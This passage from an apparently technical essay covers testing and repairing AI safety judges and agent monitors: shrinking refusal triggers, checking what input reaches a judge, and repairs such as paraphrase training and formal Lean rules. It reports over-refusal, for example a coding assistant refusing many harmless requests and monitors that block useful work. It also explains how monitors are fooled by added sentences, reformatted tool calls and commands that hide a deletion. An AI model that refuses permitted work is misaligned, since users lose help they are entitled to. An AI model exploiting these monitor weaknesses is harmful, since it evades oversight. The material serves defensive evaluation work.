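Shrinking can also end at a different failure from the one it started with. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to help repair programs translated from COBOL, gives the example of a program that crashes on both "abc" and "ab". A search that checks only for a crash will shrink "abc" to "ab", even if the two crashes have different causes. DDOR has the same weakness because it shrinks the request itself. Some of its fragments, such as "bomb-making", are phrases a model might reasonably refuse to discuss, even if the full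 request was harmless.

In DDOR's tests, replacing only the fragment with a more neutral phrase ended 86% of the refusals on one benchmark, but only 52% on another, where the requests were about twice as long. In many of the longer requests, the remaining words were probably enough to cause a refusal.

### Grouping flips by cause

As with compiler bugs, the number of flips is a poor guide to the number of faults. *CAFD* (2026), a study of fault detection in neural networks, calls it highly misleading to compare test methods by how many failures they find.

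The simplest way to group flips is by the edits that remain after shrinking. If fifty flips all shrink to "refund written as a shell command", they probably share a cause. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) describes a technique that groups compiler failures by the transformations that produced them. This takes little extra work because the tester already has a record of the transformations. The technique works poorly on test programs made in other ways, but equivalent variants all come from known edits. Shrinking takes the most work, so a tester with thousands of flips might shrink only a sample.

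Another option is to group flips by meaning. DDOR took 994 fragments that had made GPT-5 refuse and used an algorithm to sort them into 15 clusters, such as malware and fake documents. The search was limited to between 5 and 20 clusters, so the exact number means little. The clusters also don't identify what caused the refusals, because two fragments on the same topic, such as malware, could trigger a refusal for different reasons.

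Compiler developers can usually settle whether two failures are the same bug by correcting the faulty lines of code and checking whether both failures disappear. A neural network has no such lines, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) notes that developers have to retrain it instead. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds that a wrong classification doesn't necessarily imply a bug, because no trained network can guarantee complete accuracy. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a tool for repairing neural networks, leaves open whether a network that misbehaves contains a fault at all.

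A group of flips can count as one bug if a single repair removes them all, including those on transcripts not used to make the repair. The number of bugs then depends partly on the repair, since retraining may remove several unrelated weaknesses at once.

### Checking what the judge received

Some errors come from incomplete input rather than from the judge. The monitor in Im's experiment rejected a legitimate change because it received only the first 800 characters of a tool result. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which the software that turned recorded runs into text for the judge left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review were blank. The automatic checks still passed. One compared each file with its recorded fingerprint, which showed only that the text hadn't changed since the software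 wrote it.

The problem was not clear from the verdicts. When the judges saw each run only up to the step in question, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of the 30 wrong steps with the calls missing and 20 after the researchers restored them. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were wrong, but also 22 of the 27 that were correct.

Equivalent variants would not expose this fault. If the judge never receives the tool calls, its input is the same whether a refund is written in JSON or as a shell command, so the verdict stays the same and the judge passes. A must-change control, such as changing the refund in the call from €60 to €600, can expose the fault. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may never have received the amount.

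Xia and colleagues propose four tests for the software that prepares the judge's input:

- Does all the required content reach the judge?
- Does each automatic check detect a violation of the requirement it covers?
- Does a failed check stop the process?
- Does the judge read exactly the file that passed the check?

In their pipeline, three added safeguards stopped 18 of 19 deliberately introduced faults, and the remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran. The researchers knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they studied only one pipeline with 30 runs, so the safeguards may catch fewer faults in other pipelines. But the tests don't need an AI judge, so it makes sense to run them before changing the judge.

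### Repairs that leave the judge as it is

Once the input is right, a developer can choose among several repairs:

| Repair | What it can remove | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convert actions to a standard format | flips caused by format | a faulty conversion hides what the agent is about to do |
| Rewrite the grading prompt | flips caused by tone and framing | the judge ignores context that matters |
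| Take the majority of several runs | random flips | consistent errors remain |
| Train on paraphrases | flips caused by wording | the judge treats different cases alike |
| Train on matched safe and unsafe actions | reliance on cues such as a tool's name | the judge blocks too much |
| Use formal rules | flips on clauses the rules cover | the rules block useful work or miss other harm |

Converting actions to a standard format is the most certain fix where it applies. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that turns ToolRosetta's Python and shell calls back into JSON. The monitor then receives its original input, so the 21- to 47-point rises in false positives necessarily disappear.

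The parser can't do this for prose or for arbitrary code. A shell command might contain a loop, or issue a refund and then delete the customer's account. If the parser read only the refund, the monitor would approve the command and the deletion would run too. The parser should therefore convert only commands that it can read completely and pass all others to the monitor unchanged.

Rewriting the prompt takes nearly as little work. In *Style Over Substance*, the stricter prompt told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only actionable harmful content. It cut the flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7% for the brief refusal and from 4.8% to zero for the ethical reflection, and three other wrappers on harmful replies also caused fewer flips. Since one change to the prompt reduced all five kinds of flip, a tester could reasonably treat them as one bug.

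The stricter prompt did worse on refusals that ended with a lecture about danger, where the flip rate rose from 0.4% to 2.3%. Six refusals changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way, but six is too few to be significant after correction for multiple tests. The two prompts also differ in length and wording, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the instruction to ignore framing.

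Taking the majority of three runs was a much weaker repair, which lowered the rate for the brief refusal only to 18.2%.

### Training the judge

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the six small judges they had tested to give paraphrases of a reply the same score. The judge gives each paraphrase i a safety score pᵢ between 0 and 1. Training then reduces the average distance from a common target p̂:

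L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The method needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. If the judge rates a few paraphrases much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores, so that those few don't pull it up. If the judge rates a few much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise the target is slightly below the median, for example the 40th percentile.

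After training, the average flip rate fell for all six judges. It fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger LLaMA Guard and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy on a test set with human labels rose by one to three points for five judges and hardly changed for the sixth. But both ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy, so a judge can become much more consistent and still be inaccurate.

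The improvement carried over only partly to styles not in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips fell for replies the judges had confidently rated unsafe, but for replies they had confidently rated safe, flips increased for three of the six judges.

Paraphrase training teaches a judge which differences between transcripts to ignore. StepGuard, the specialised monitor whose error rates barely changed on ToolRosetta, is also trained to notice the differences that make a run unsafe. Zheng and colleagues generate runs in groups of four. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action. Two others are identical up to that point, but the agent declines the action in one and finds a safe alternative in the other. The fourth is a harmless run with the same tools, so the monitor can't learn that a particular tool is always dangerous.

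Training on 3,000 examples produced a monitor that blocked too much. It was right on 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class the monitor currently judges less accurately. This raised accuracy on safe cases to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%. An ordinary version of the reinforcement learning reached 75.3% on safe cases and 88.3% on unsafe ones.

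The balance also mattered when the monitor supervised a working agent. On AgentDojo, the balanced version raised the share of harmless tasks completed from the ordinary version's 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose by only 0.3 points. On AgentHarm, StepGuard cut the agent's score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

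Researchers could test whether the matched examples explain StepGuard's steadiness on ToolRosetta by training two otherwise identical monitors, one with the matched examples and one without.

### Replacing the judge with rules

For some clauses, a developer does not need an AI judge. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their guard allows a tool call only if a permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no necessary fact is missing. The refund policy, for example, would require an earlier eligibility check for the same order.

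The researchers proved that the guard allows a call exactly when the formal policy does. Like other guards made of fixed rules, it always makes the same decision on the same input. When they replayed 7,720 decisions from one set of tests, none changed.

In simulated customer service, agents based on five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. They completed 70.9% of their tasks when the guard explained its refusals and 72.7% without a guard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

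On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, in large part because the guard could allow reading but not writing. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely involved writing, that share stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

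The proof doesn't cover the translation of the original policy into Lean, which people had to correct by hand. The guard also can't stop harm in the agent's replies, and attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs. It blocks general shell commands because it can't work out their effects, so it would be little use to most coding agents. A company could use rules like these for specific clauses and an AI judge for the rest.

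### When a repair goes too far

A judge that gives every reply the same score has a paraphrase training loss of zero, even though it can't tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Pinneri and Louizos found a milder version of this problem when they used the average score as the training target. Verdicts flipped much less often, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy dropped by about one point. Some judges no longer confidently rated any test reply as unsafe.

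Training toward their preferred target can also make a judge give both variants the same wrong answer. Before training, LLaMA Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21, which counts as unsafe, and the supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, which counts as safe. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so both count as unsafe, even though the second is an ordinary security instruction.

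The two sentences don't mean quite the same thing either, since only one allows authorised visitors. The model that filtered the paraphrases often makes this kind of mistake. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Deliberate paraphrases are probably equivalent more often than the pairs in that test, but training on false equivalents teaches a judge to ignore real differences.

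Must-change controls can detect this. Suppose a repair lowers a judge's excess flip rate from 6% to 1%, but its paired difference on the controls falls from 0.75 to 0.40. The judge is steadier mainly because it has become less responsive to violations, so the developer should reject the repair.

The controls should include cases where the feature that the repair taught the judge to ignore does matter. For example, if a prompt tells the judge to disregard professional framing, one control could use a policy that allows dosage advice only for verified doctors, and remove the tool result that verifies the doctor. The tester should also keep some kinds of edit out of training, because a judge may learn to handle only the edits it was trained on.

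### Do the errors matter in use?

A developer may object that real transcripts seldom look like test variants. Compiler testers face the same objection, and *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on Clang. The study used 27 bugs that automated testing tools had found with artificial programs, ten that users had reported, and eight that researchers had found while formally verifying optimisations. The researchers compiled 309 Linux packages with and without each bug in the compiler.

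Of the 27 bugs from automated testing, 12 changed the machine code of at least one package. But the packages' own tests found only one resulting failure, in the command shell zsh, from a bug that an EMI tool had detected. A separate check on the database SQLite found one more failure, in the code that ran the test rather than in SQLite itself. The ten bugs that users had reported did no more damage, as two changed machine code and one caused a test failure.

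Bugs found with artificial programs therefore mattered at least as much as bugs found by users, but neither kind mattered often. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that Clang's developers had already fixed the bugs that affect common code. The packages' tests also typically run only about half the code, so they could have missed some failures.

AI judges are far less mature than Clang. Orion needed thousands of tests for each bug it reported, whereas one added sentence reversed a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Someone who wants harmful text to pass can add such a sentence on purpose, so the risk may be higher than the frequency of these sentences in ordinary traffic suggests.

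The effect of an accidental error depends heavily on how often the wording or format that triggers it occurs. If one harmful reply in 1,000 happens to begin with a brief refusal, a flip rate of 19.9% on those replies would let through only about 0.02% of all harmful replies. But if half of an agent's harmless actions are shell commands, and the monitor's false-positive rate is 21 points higher on those, its overall false-positive rate would rise by more than ten points. Coding agents normally use shell commands rather than the artificial JSON calls in the benchmark.

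No published study seems to report how often real transcripts contain a detail that flips a judge's verdict. In the DDOR study, Aider, a real coding assistant, refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests. But the study generated those requests from phrases known to trigger refusals, so the 40% rate doesn't show how often programmers run into this problem. Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate comes from real tool calls, but it combines errors caused by irrelevant details with other errors.

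A company could measure this on its own logs by adapting Marcozzi and colleagues' method. It would count how often a feature such as a shell command occurs, rewrite those actions in a plainer, equivalent form, and measure how many verdicts change beyond the noise floor. People would then review the changed verdicts to see whether the monitor had blocked useful work or allowed harm. The original transcripts are real and only the comparison versions are artificial, so the objection about unrealistic variants is much weaker here.
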